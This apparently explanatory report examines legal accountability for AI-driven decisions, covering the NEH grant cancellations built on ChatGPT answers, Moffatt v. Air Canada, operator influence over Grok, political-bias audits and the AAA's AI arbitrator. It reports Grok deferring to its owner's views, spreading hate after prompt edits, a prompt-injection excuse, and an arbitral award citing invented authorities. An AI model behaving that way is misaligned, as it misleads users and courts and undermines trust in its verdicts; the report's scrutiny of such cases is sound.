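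Fox's testimony suggests that he used ChatGPT to justify cancelling grants. He testified that he used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and that he reviewed the cleared grants to find more to cancel. Someone testing whether the staff had judged correctly would also have asked why a grant might *not* relate to DEI, and checked at least a sample of the answers. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

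### What the plaintiffs said and what the court found

Some of these details come from the plaintiffs and others from the court. In a statement of undisputed facts, one side lists what it thinks nobody can seriously contest, with references to the evidence, and the other side admits or disputes each item. The judge then decides whether any real dispute remains that needs a trial. McMahon decided that none did, so she held no trial and based her account on documents and sworn interviews.

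| | Plaintiffs' statement | McMahon's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that ChatGPT assessed | 1,162 | No total, but cites a spreadsheet range of 1,162 rows |
| The prompt | Includes a ban on two stock phrases | Quotes it without the ban |
| Who at NEH knew about ChatGPT | Nobody | McDonald did not |
| Grants listed as DEI | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Grants that nobody had flagged | About 400 reviewed | No total, but her other figures imply about 420 cancelled |
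| Grants spared | About 40 | About 40 |

The two accounts agree closely, and the government admitted several important points, including that Fox had not given ChatGPT a definition of DEI. Only the plaintiffs' statement says that ChatGPT never gave a project's focus on a majority group, such as white people or men, as its reason for answering yes.

The main factual dispute was over who had decided to cancel the grants. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", which would have helped the government. McMahon gave this no weight because McDonald had written the opposite in an email, DOGE had overruled him, and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

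### "The devil made me do it"

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. According to her, the government suggested that any classification by viewpoint had been "ChatGPT's doing, rather than the Government's". In the passages she quotes from its brief, the government made the milder claim that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform" the rationale. Fox likewise called the answers an "intermediary step".

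These two defences conflict. If ChatGPT classified the grants, the officials can say the judgment wasn't theirs, but if it only helped with an early step, they made the judgment themselves and are plainly responsible for it.

McMahon rejected both arguments. She compared the first to "The devil made me do it", the catchphrase that a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson used to excuse her behaviour. Her legal reasoning started from DOGE's control of ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". She also compared the argument to a lawyer filing a brief with invented cases and blaming the chatbot, and noted that most lawyers caught doing this accept their punishment.

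She answered the "intermediary step" defence by noting that the government could not point to one grant where Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. SDNY Blog's summary of the decision highlights the same reasoning. Fox had also endorsed some of ChatGPT's answers under oath. When asked why the Colfax documentary was DEI, he said that it focused on "a singular race".

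Later in the ruling, McMahon stated more broadly that if the government adopts an AI's classifications as part of its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. This principle doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the prompt. An agency that bought a finished scoring system and acted on its scores would presumably be just as responsible, even if no official knew what criteria it used.

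McMahon was much less forgiving than the participants in the experiments on blame, who punished selfish choices slightly less when an adviser had recommended them. But they were deciding how much punishment someone deserved, while she was deciding whether to uphold the cancellations, and the fact that a machine suggested them doesn't help the government defend them.

### The other grounds of the decision

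The ruling would probably have gone the same way if Fox had classified every grant by hand. McMahon gave three grounds, and none of them depends on AI being unreliable:

- **No authority:** Congress gave power over these grants to the agency's chair. DOGE was supposed to advise, and no law allowed it to choose which grants to cancel.
- **Free speech:** the government may set priorities for future funding, but it may not withdraw grants for private scholarship because it dislikes the views they express. McMahon held that cancelling grants for their perceived link to DEI did this. She also held that cancelling others because they dated from the Biden administration punished a perceived political association.
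- **Equal protection:** DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants.

McMahon held that the cancellations would have violated the First Amendment even if every grant had been classified correctly. She gave pages of examples of absurd classifications, including a whaling museum and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, but said it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label led to cancellation either way.

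ChatGPT mattered most to the equal protection claim. Its written explanations were supposed to justify the cancellations, but they became some of the best evidence against them. Hundreds of the explanations showed that a grant counted as DEI because it concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. The two veterans' programmes were a particularly clear comparison. If ChatGPT had returned only a score between 0 and 100, the plaintiffs would still have had Fox's keyword list and testimony, but they would have had to infer much more about why each grant was selected.

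McMahon did not decide whether relying on unchecked ChatGPT answers is itself unlawful. Some of the plaintiffs had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations for their actions. That claim was the most natural place to ask whether a one-line prompt and a pasted reply count as such an explanation. But two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants, and McMahon left the claim undecided because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

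The same orders create some doubt about the rest of the ruling. The government argued that the case was about contracts and belonged in a specialised court that handles claims for money. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and weren't asking her to order payment. An appeal court would consider that question afresh, and other trial judges don't have to follow her answer.

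She declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the letters, and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The order doesn't require immediate payment, and the agency can still manage the grants by lawful means.

### An airline and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in a much smaller dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and then apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

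Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one page of the site was more reliable than another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

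In both cases, the organisation's argument sounds worse in the decision's paraphrase than in the words attributed to the organisation. Neither organisation seems to have claimed outright that software can bear legal responsibility. But each wanted to benefit from the software without answering for what it produced, and neither could name anyone else who would.

The grounds were different, though. No Air Canada employee had seen the answer before Moffatt relied on it, so the airline was responsible because it had put the chatbot in front of customers and owed them reasonable care. In the grants case, officials themselves acted on ChatGPT's answers. Together, the decisions cover an organisation that uses a machine to communicate on its behalf and one that adopts a machine's answers as its own reasons. They are only a small-claims decision and a trial judge's ruling, from different countries,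 and McMahon's reasoning about the Constitution doesn't apply to a private employer who rejects applicants on a chatbot's advice.

Both decisions also concern organisations. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official roles, and McMahon did not order either man to pay damages. OpenAI was not a party, so she had no reason to consider whether a developer shares responsibility for how officials use its product. Because Fox apparently accepted every "Yes", she also didn't have to say how much checking an official must do before a decision based on a chatbot's suggestion counts as properly reasoned.

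### When nobody knows that a machine was involved

Unlike Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the grant recipients had nothing comparable. The government at first gave the court an official record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In December 2025, McMahon held that this record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more. The government then produced about 3,700 further documents, including the first evidence of ChatGPT's role.

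The plaintiffs won a temporary order before this evidence came out, so they had already shown without ChatGPT's answers that the cancellations were probably unconstitutional. They needed the later evidence to prove that DOGE had made the decisions. McMahon had not been persuaded earlier that they were likely to win on that point.

National scholarly associations needed months of litigation and a court order to find out what Fox had typed. Few people who lose a grant, a job or a benefit can do the same. A right to contest an automated decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know a machine was involved. McMahon's principle has the same limitation, because a court can hold an agency to an AI's classifications only if somebody can show that the agency used them.

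Fox's use of ChatGPT's answers was fairly easy to show because he had kept the spreadsheet of them, and the same sentences appeared word for word in the list he sent to McDonald. If he had deleted the spreadsheet and rewritten the rationales himself, the list would have looked like one official's opinion of about a thousand grants.

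## What happens to oversight when the operator shapes the answers

An agency that writes its own prompt, as DOGE did for the humanities grants, can steer the answers in one way, but the company behind a chatbot can steer them in several ways and across millions of conversations at once.

The operator's influence over the answers matters most when the operator has a stake in the argument. Grok is the best-documented case because it answers publicly on a social network that shares its owner, who is often the subject of the argument.

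### Where an operator can intervene

| Point of influence | What the operator can do | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and feedback | Choose what the model learns from and which answers to reward | Very little beyond the finished answers and whatever the company says about its methods |
| System prompt | Give standing instructions, for example about which sources to distrust | The text, if the operator publishes it, but not whether that is everything the model receives |
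| Choice of sources | Decide which websites or posts the model can search | Any links in the answer, but not the pages that the search passed over |
| Display | Show a summary, a list of links, a warning or a refusal | Their own screen, but not what other users get |
| Published accuracy claims | Choose which tests to run and which results to report | The reported score and sometimes the questions, but rarely the unreported tests |
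| Later edits | Delete answers, or change the model or its prompt | Whatever somebody saved beforehand |

Changing only the sources a model uses can change its verdict. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven Japanese parties a made-up voter should support, and collected 36,300 answers. According to Stanford APARC, letting a model search X pushed its recommendations to the left, the opposite of what people familiar with American arguments on X would have expected. One model also retrieved pages from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classified the site as news media. An operator can therefore influence political advice without meaning to, and in a direction its owner would dislike.

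Changes to what an AI system displays can be hard to notice. During an audit of answers to voters' questions, States United's *AI and Elections* recorded that Google's AI stopped writing summaries around 2 February 2026 and began returning only lists of links. The change seemed to affect questions about elections more than others. It may have been a sensible precaution, but a voter who got a list could not tell that someone with a different question still got a summary.

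### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, even to people who had asked about something else. The phrase refers to a baseless claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said two days later that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early on 14 May. In the statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's internal policies.

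xAI had given much the same explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. A review process already existed, but whoever made the May change had got around it, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

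People noticed the change because it affected answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that affected only answers to questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer, since each asker would have seen a relevant reply and had nothing to compare it to. Only xAI could say whether the change was unauthorised.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. In the PolitiFact report *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thinks Grok's instructions, its training and the material it drew on all probably contributed.

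xAI attributed Grok's behavior to old instructions, rather than to the new line in the prompt that had looked like the obvious cause. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. They stayed active for 16 hours. Musk also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so people could manipulate it.

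These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. Publishing a prompt helps only if the system is using it, and if xAI's account is right, anyone who read the published prompt on 8 July would presumably not have seen the instructions that did the most damage.

Many of the posts soon disappeared. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that xAI was removing them and had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech. Few people would want xAI to leave praise of Hitler online, but removing the posts also removed the public record of what had gone wrong, and anyone who wanted to study it had to rely on copies others had made.

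### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after it paused Grok's replies on X. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. Before answering, Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Willison (2025) remarked that a user could "watch it literally do a search on X" for Musk's views.

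The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides. The Associated Press report in The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) says only that Grok 4 "sometimes" searched for Musk's position.

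The official system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and it called for sources representing all sides on contentious topics. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred whose opinion should count. xAI similarly said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it should align with the company or with Musk.

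So an owner's opinions can affect a verdict without anyone instructing the model to follow them. A reader who checked only the published prompt would have concluded that Grok was impartial. People learned of the searches because Grok 4 displayed a log of its reasoning, including what it looked up.

xAI responded by changing the prompt. The new version said that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which outsiders could not inspect. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* pointed out that month, xAI had published its prompts but very little about its training data or methods.

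### Does Grok take its owner's side?

Grok often contradicts Musk. A month after these changes, it backed Altman against him. In November 2025, when users gave it sample ballots, it recommended voting for Democrats in Virginia and for Governor Newsom's redistricting measure in California. *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) is a dismayed account from the conservative site PJ Media, whose writer got the California answer firsthand. The evidence is only a few screenshots, but xAI had evidently not made Grok a reliable supporter of Musk's politics.

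A larger test in October 2026 had a very different result. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. The group used the companies' APIs with web search turned on, asked about each race three times, and told the models not to hedge. Grok chose a major-party candidate in 1,038 of its 1,437 answers, and 92% of those candidates were Republicans. GPT chose one in 1,111 answers, and 97% of those were Democrats. Most of the other answers were refusals.

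The conditions differed too much to conclude that Grok had changed sides. The 2025 users supplied a ballot, while Convovo named only the race. Convovo also used a newer model through the API, which may behave differently from the public chatbot. When Convovo listed the candidates and their parties and turned search off, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. In the ordinary chat apps, both Grok and ChatGPT refused to answer the original question.

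Convovo also found that each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of extra text, although the researchers had added no system prompt. A token is a word or part of one, so this may have been around 900 words. The researchers could not read or remove the text. It might have been only instructions for using the search tool, but nobody outside xAI could check, even though the company had begun publishing Grok's prompts more than a year earlier.

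A chatbot's hostile answer about its operator doesn't prove that it is independent, either. In August 2026, Grok posted false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the explanation given was prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. If that was the cause, the accusations came from whoever planted the text and aren't evidence about xAI's influence over Grok. Even genuine contradictions show only that the operator doesn't control every answer, and an operator could protect itself by influencing answers on only a few subjects.

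### When the product judges its maker

Someone who suspects X of hiding their posts can tag Grok and ask. Grok may well answer honestly, as it did when it cited reports that Musk had changed X's algorithm to promote himself. But the company under suspicion can alter the model, its instructions and its sources before the question arrives. This conflict of interest would be obvious in a court or a newspaper complaints department, but it is easy to overlook in a thread on X because Grok's replies look the same whether or not they concern Musk.

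The problem extends to explanations of what went wrong. The July 2025 statement about removing antisemitic posts used "we", so staff presumably wrote it, but it appeared on Grok's own account, which also publishes the model's automatic replies. A model has no special information about why it malfunctioned unless somebody gives it the relevant records. If a user asks Grok what caused an error, it can produce a fluent explanation that nobody at xAI has checked, and readers may mistake it for the company's findings.

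Readers discount Grok to some extent, as the partisan split in responses to its fact-checks shows. But they seem to do so according to their politics, which is a poor guide to where the operator has interfered. A Democrat may reject a correct answer about vaccines while a Republican accepts a slanted one about Musk.

### Repair or bias

All operators correct their models, and they should, but outsiders can't always tell a correction from a new distortion. xAI described the July 2025 prompt change as a way to make Grok more independent of Musk, and the prompt's wording supports that description. The promised fix to the model itself is harder to assess. If Grok later stopped searching for Musk's posts, it might have stopped deferring to him, or training might have removed the search but not the deference. In the second case, outsiders would have lost the only visible sign of the deference.

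Musk's promise in August 2025 to reduce Grok's reliance on "legacy media" raises the same difficulty, because knowing that the sources changed isn't enough to tell whether Grok became more accurate. It would have if Grok had been repeating newspapers' mistakes, but if the newspapers were right about Musk, the change would shield him from accurate reporting.

When an operator changes a model, outsiders can test whether the change was a repair by asking the model the same few hundred factual questions before and after. An improvement in accuracy is good evidence that it was. But somebody has to have run the test before the change, and outsiders usually don't know that one is coming. The test also doesn't work for questions like who is more trustworthy, which have no answer key, so people will judge the change by whether they like the new answers.

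### A hundred people quoting one model

If 100 people in a dispute all quote an AI in support of the same conclusion, it can look like a consensus. How strongly their agreement supports the conclusion depends on whether the verdicts tend to be wrong together. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two verdicts. It is 0 if knowing one verdict's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err in the same way.

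Suppose the verdicts are numerical estimates, each with error variance σ². Variance measures how widely the errors spread. The average of *n* such estimates has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be just as informative:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

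| Correlation *r* | 10 verdicts are worth | 100 verdicts are worth | 1,000 verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent verdicts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between verdicts, no matter how many people join in. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred verdicts count as about two independent ones, and another nine hundred add practically nothing.

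The formula is exact only for averages of numbers, so it is a rough guide for verdicts such as "true" or "Musk". The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. It would be wrong to estimate *r* from how often verdicts agree, because accurate sources agree just because they are right. But a high correlation is plausible when people put the same question to the same model, because the answers depend on the same training, the same instructions and often the same web pages.

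People who read the same newspaper also form correlated opinions, but by changing one model, an operator can shift every user's verdicts in the same direction at the same time. If the change introduces an error, other users who might otherwise have caught it will get the same error when they check.

### Companies' tests of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. A grading model looked for five faults:

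- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

It then gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

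OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues make up about 5.75% of American use of Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would allow for up to one biased answer in every 575 political ones. That would still be a low rate, though the comparison mixes two companies' users and treats conversations and responses as the same thing.

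The more serious limitations are that OpenAI wrote the standard, used its own GPT-5 thinking model as the grader, and left out answers that depend on web search. Such a test would not have covered Grok's lookups of Musk's posts.

Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic, one from a left-leaning position and one from a right-leaning one, and compares the replies. It also scores whether the replies engage with opposing views and how often the model refuses. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 96%, Claude 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 66%. Two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's own model, which makes it less likely that Anthropic designed the test to win. Anthropic also made the test public so other developers could repeat it.

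A Claude model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Both graders were applying a defensible idea of fairness, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

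A model could score high on this test by arguing equally well for both parties, yet still pick the same one whenever a user demands a name. Anthropic found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, so it makes sense for companies to concentrate on other requests. But people who want something to quote against an opponent are unusually likely to demand a one-word answer, as Musk did, and these tests give little assurance that such answers are unbiased.

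### The Model Spec and federal rules

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. At the time of the bias test, the spec included a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together": ChatGPT should be objective by default, and the user should stay in control. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

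A public standard lets a critic argue that an answer violates the company's own policy, rather than only complain about its tone. But the standard can't show whether training achieved what the company intended. The new approach, which relies more on judgment than on specific rules, may produce better answers, but poor judgment is harder to prove than a broken rule.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing information such as its system prompt, specifications or test results.

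The order covers what agencies buy, so it doesn't apply to Grok's posts on X. Disclosing the system prompt also wouldn't have revealed Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views. The government is also a party to many of these disputes, so an official who decides whether a model is neutral may have a stake in how it answers. For example, the order names DEI as ideological dogma, and the same administration cancelled hundreds of grants based on ChatGPT's answers about DEI.

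Companies have a commercial reason to satisfy the government. Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* is more cynical, citing model answers about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" as evidence that the company was adapting Claude to political demands. Both accounts could be true, since a company might remove a real bias because a politician complained about it.

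### Outside audits

Independent researchers can choose questions that a company would rather avoid. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default consumer models of six developers, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each state, it used 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, plus five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims. The researchers checked accuracy, sources, the handling of false claims, and whether Spanish speakers got worse answers. Most of the questions have an official answer, so the audit avoids much of the argument over what counts as neutral but is of limited help with disputes about blame or values.

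Audits also go out of date quickly. ISD's September 2026 report covered Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, but by late October Convovo was testing Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Models can also change during a study, as Google's did. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes an audit of the 2024 campaign which found that the traits chatbots associated with each candidate shifted over time. The answers were also "sensitive to steering", so a user's wording could explain some of what looks like a company's bias.

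Most audits use fresh accounts or APIs, which leaves out anything the chatbot remembers about a real user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested real users' accounts just before the midterms. In the study, 160 Americans in five states asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two memory-off answers showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told which answers were personalised.

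With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, so memory won't explain why two people get opposite verdicts. But a Democrat and a Republican who each check a claim on their own phone may both get an answer tilted slightly in their favour.

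The judges in this audit were models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They didn't know which answers were personalised, so any general political lean they have should largely cancel out when personalised answers are compared with the others. That lean would matter more in an audit that ranked companies against each other. Researchers will keep being tempted to use the companies' models as judges because rating thousands of answers by hand is expensive.

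### Comparing several models

The easiest safeguard for an ordinary person is to ask another company's model. Two operators are unlikely to make the same hidden change at the same time, so disagreement between their models is a useful warning. In Convovo's results, somebody who asked only GPT whom to vote for would have received nearly the opposite advice from somebody who asked only Grok. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a broader comparison, in which The Washington Post put political questions to models from six developers, including the right-wing network Gab.

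Disagreement between models doesn't show who is right, and the truth need not lie halfway between two that lean in opposite directions. Agreement, such as that between Grok and Perplexity, is also inconclusive, because models can rely on the same pages. In the States United audit, Wikipedia alone accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links the systems cited.

AI products from different companies may use the same model. In *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, Constantin (2026) reports that xAI's Grok Bot will use Anthropic's model for some of its work. Grok Bot isn't necessarily the system that replies when people tag Grok on X, but a person who gets a verdict from Grok Bot and then asks Claude for a second opinion could be consulting the same model twice.

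## Procedures that let people contest a machine's verdict

Asking a second chatbot can show that a verdict may be unreliable, but it gives the other side no more say. For both sides to accept a machine's verdict as a decision, they would need to agree on the system before knowing its answer, give their own accounts, and have some way to challenge a mistake. Arbitration already works roughly like this. The two sides agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, and courts enforce the result with very little review.

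### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit organisation that has administered private disputes since 1926. On 3 November 2025 it opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the training used more than 1,500 awards.

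The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version of 18 February, and the explanations on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describe how a case proceeds:

1. **Consent:** the claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and any case that the parties' contract sends to AAA arbitration follows the ordinary rules.
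2. **Submissions:** the claimant, the respondent and then the claimant again each have ten business days to file arguments and evidence. The system and the human arbitrator may not consider anything else.
3. **Checking:** the system summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
4. **Analysis:** the system lists the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit, then analyses them.
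5. **Award:** the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and normally has to issue it within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The third step deals with one-sided accounts. It lets a builder, for example, point out a misread invoice before the system drafts anything. A wife whose husband consults ChatGPT alone has no such chance to correct its account of their quarrel.

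The parties can't check the part that decides the case, because they never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A builder may confirm that the system has his argument right, but if he loses, the only explanation he gets is the brief reasons in the final award. He also can't tell whether the human arbitrator changed anything in the draft. Ordinary arbitrators keep their drafts private too, but they normally write the awards they sign.

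The AAA says on its web page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules, both parties consent to the AI arbitrator making "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. These descriptions are compatible, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to opt in, because automation bias may lead an arbitrator who starts from a complete draft award to a different result from one who starts from the evidence.

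The AAA both operates the system and appoints the arbitrator. It keeps the list of arbitrators and has sole authority to interpret the rules, and its system selects the human arbitrator who will check the system's work. If a party objects that the arbitrator is biased or careless, the AAA removes that person and the system picks the replacement. The AAA has far less reason to favour one side than xAI has when Grok answers questions about Musk, because it presumably doesn't care whether the roofer or the developer wins. But it does want its product to be fast and cheap, and an arbitrator who rewrote every draft would make it slow and expensive.

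A party who suspects the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it would struggle to prove it. The rules exempt the AAA and the arbitrator from liability, and the parties agree not to call either of them to testify. After the award, a party can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical or arithmetical errors, but not to reconsider the decision.

The rules also let both sides agree at the start that the award will be advisory rather than binding, in which case neither may cite it as evidence in any other proceeding. They can then get a neutral assessment of their dispute without giving the winner something to quote against the loser.

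### Projected savings and actual cases

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution on its web page, and its FAQ attributes similar figures to "early results". But an AAA leaflet dated 8 October (American Arbitration Association, 2025) gave savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time, almost four weeks before the system took its first case. In December, Law360 (2025) described the same figures as expected savings, and in February Akin Gump attributed them to trials. The figures may turn out to be right, but they didn't originally come from live cases, and the page doesn't explain how the AAA calculated them.

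Akin Gump also reports a more ambitious projection, that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50% and about twice the advertised one. Parties who used all the time the February rules allow would wait more than nine weeks after filing, so the projection probably assumes that they file before their deadlines, or counts from a later date. The system can do little to shorten the time people spend preparing their submissions.

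The AAA's page lists five industry awards but gives no number of cases. Businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the AAA in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. In March 2026, the AAA's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described the system as open only to construction disputes. The AAA has since extended it to commercial disputes between two parties, again on documents alone, but has not yet published evidence that would let outsiders compare the quality of the system's decisions with that of ordinary arbitration decisions.

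### An award built on invented authorities

Users of the AAA's system know that an AI will draft their award, but the parties in a Quebec case had not agreed to this. Osman, a care home in Montreal, wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when the home had beds available but no clients. Its trade association took the claim to arbitration. On 8 August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute came too late, without considering whether the authority owed the money. The agreement allowed 90 days to give notice, and the notice had come nearly three years after the authority refused to pay.

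In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court reviewed an arbitration award that cited five sources for its own legal reasoning: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Justice Martin Sheehan found that none of them existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. He annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

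Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had not followed the procedure the parties agreed on. They had chosen him from a list of ten people and were entitled to *his* decision. Sheehan also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. He could not have annulled the award for a legal error alone, since people who choose arbitration give up that kind of appeal. He found the outcome acceptable anyway, because a higher court had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

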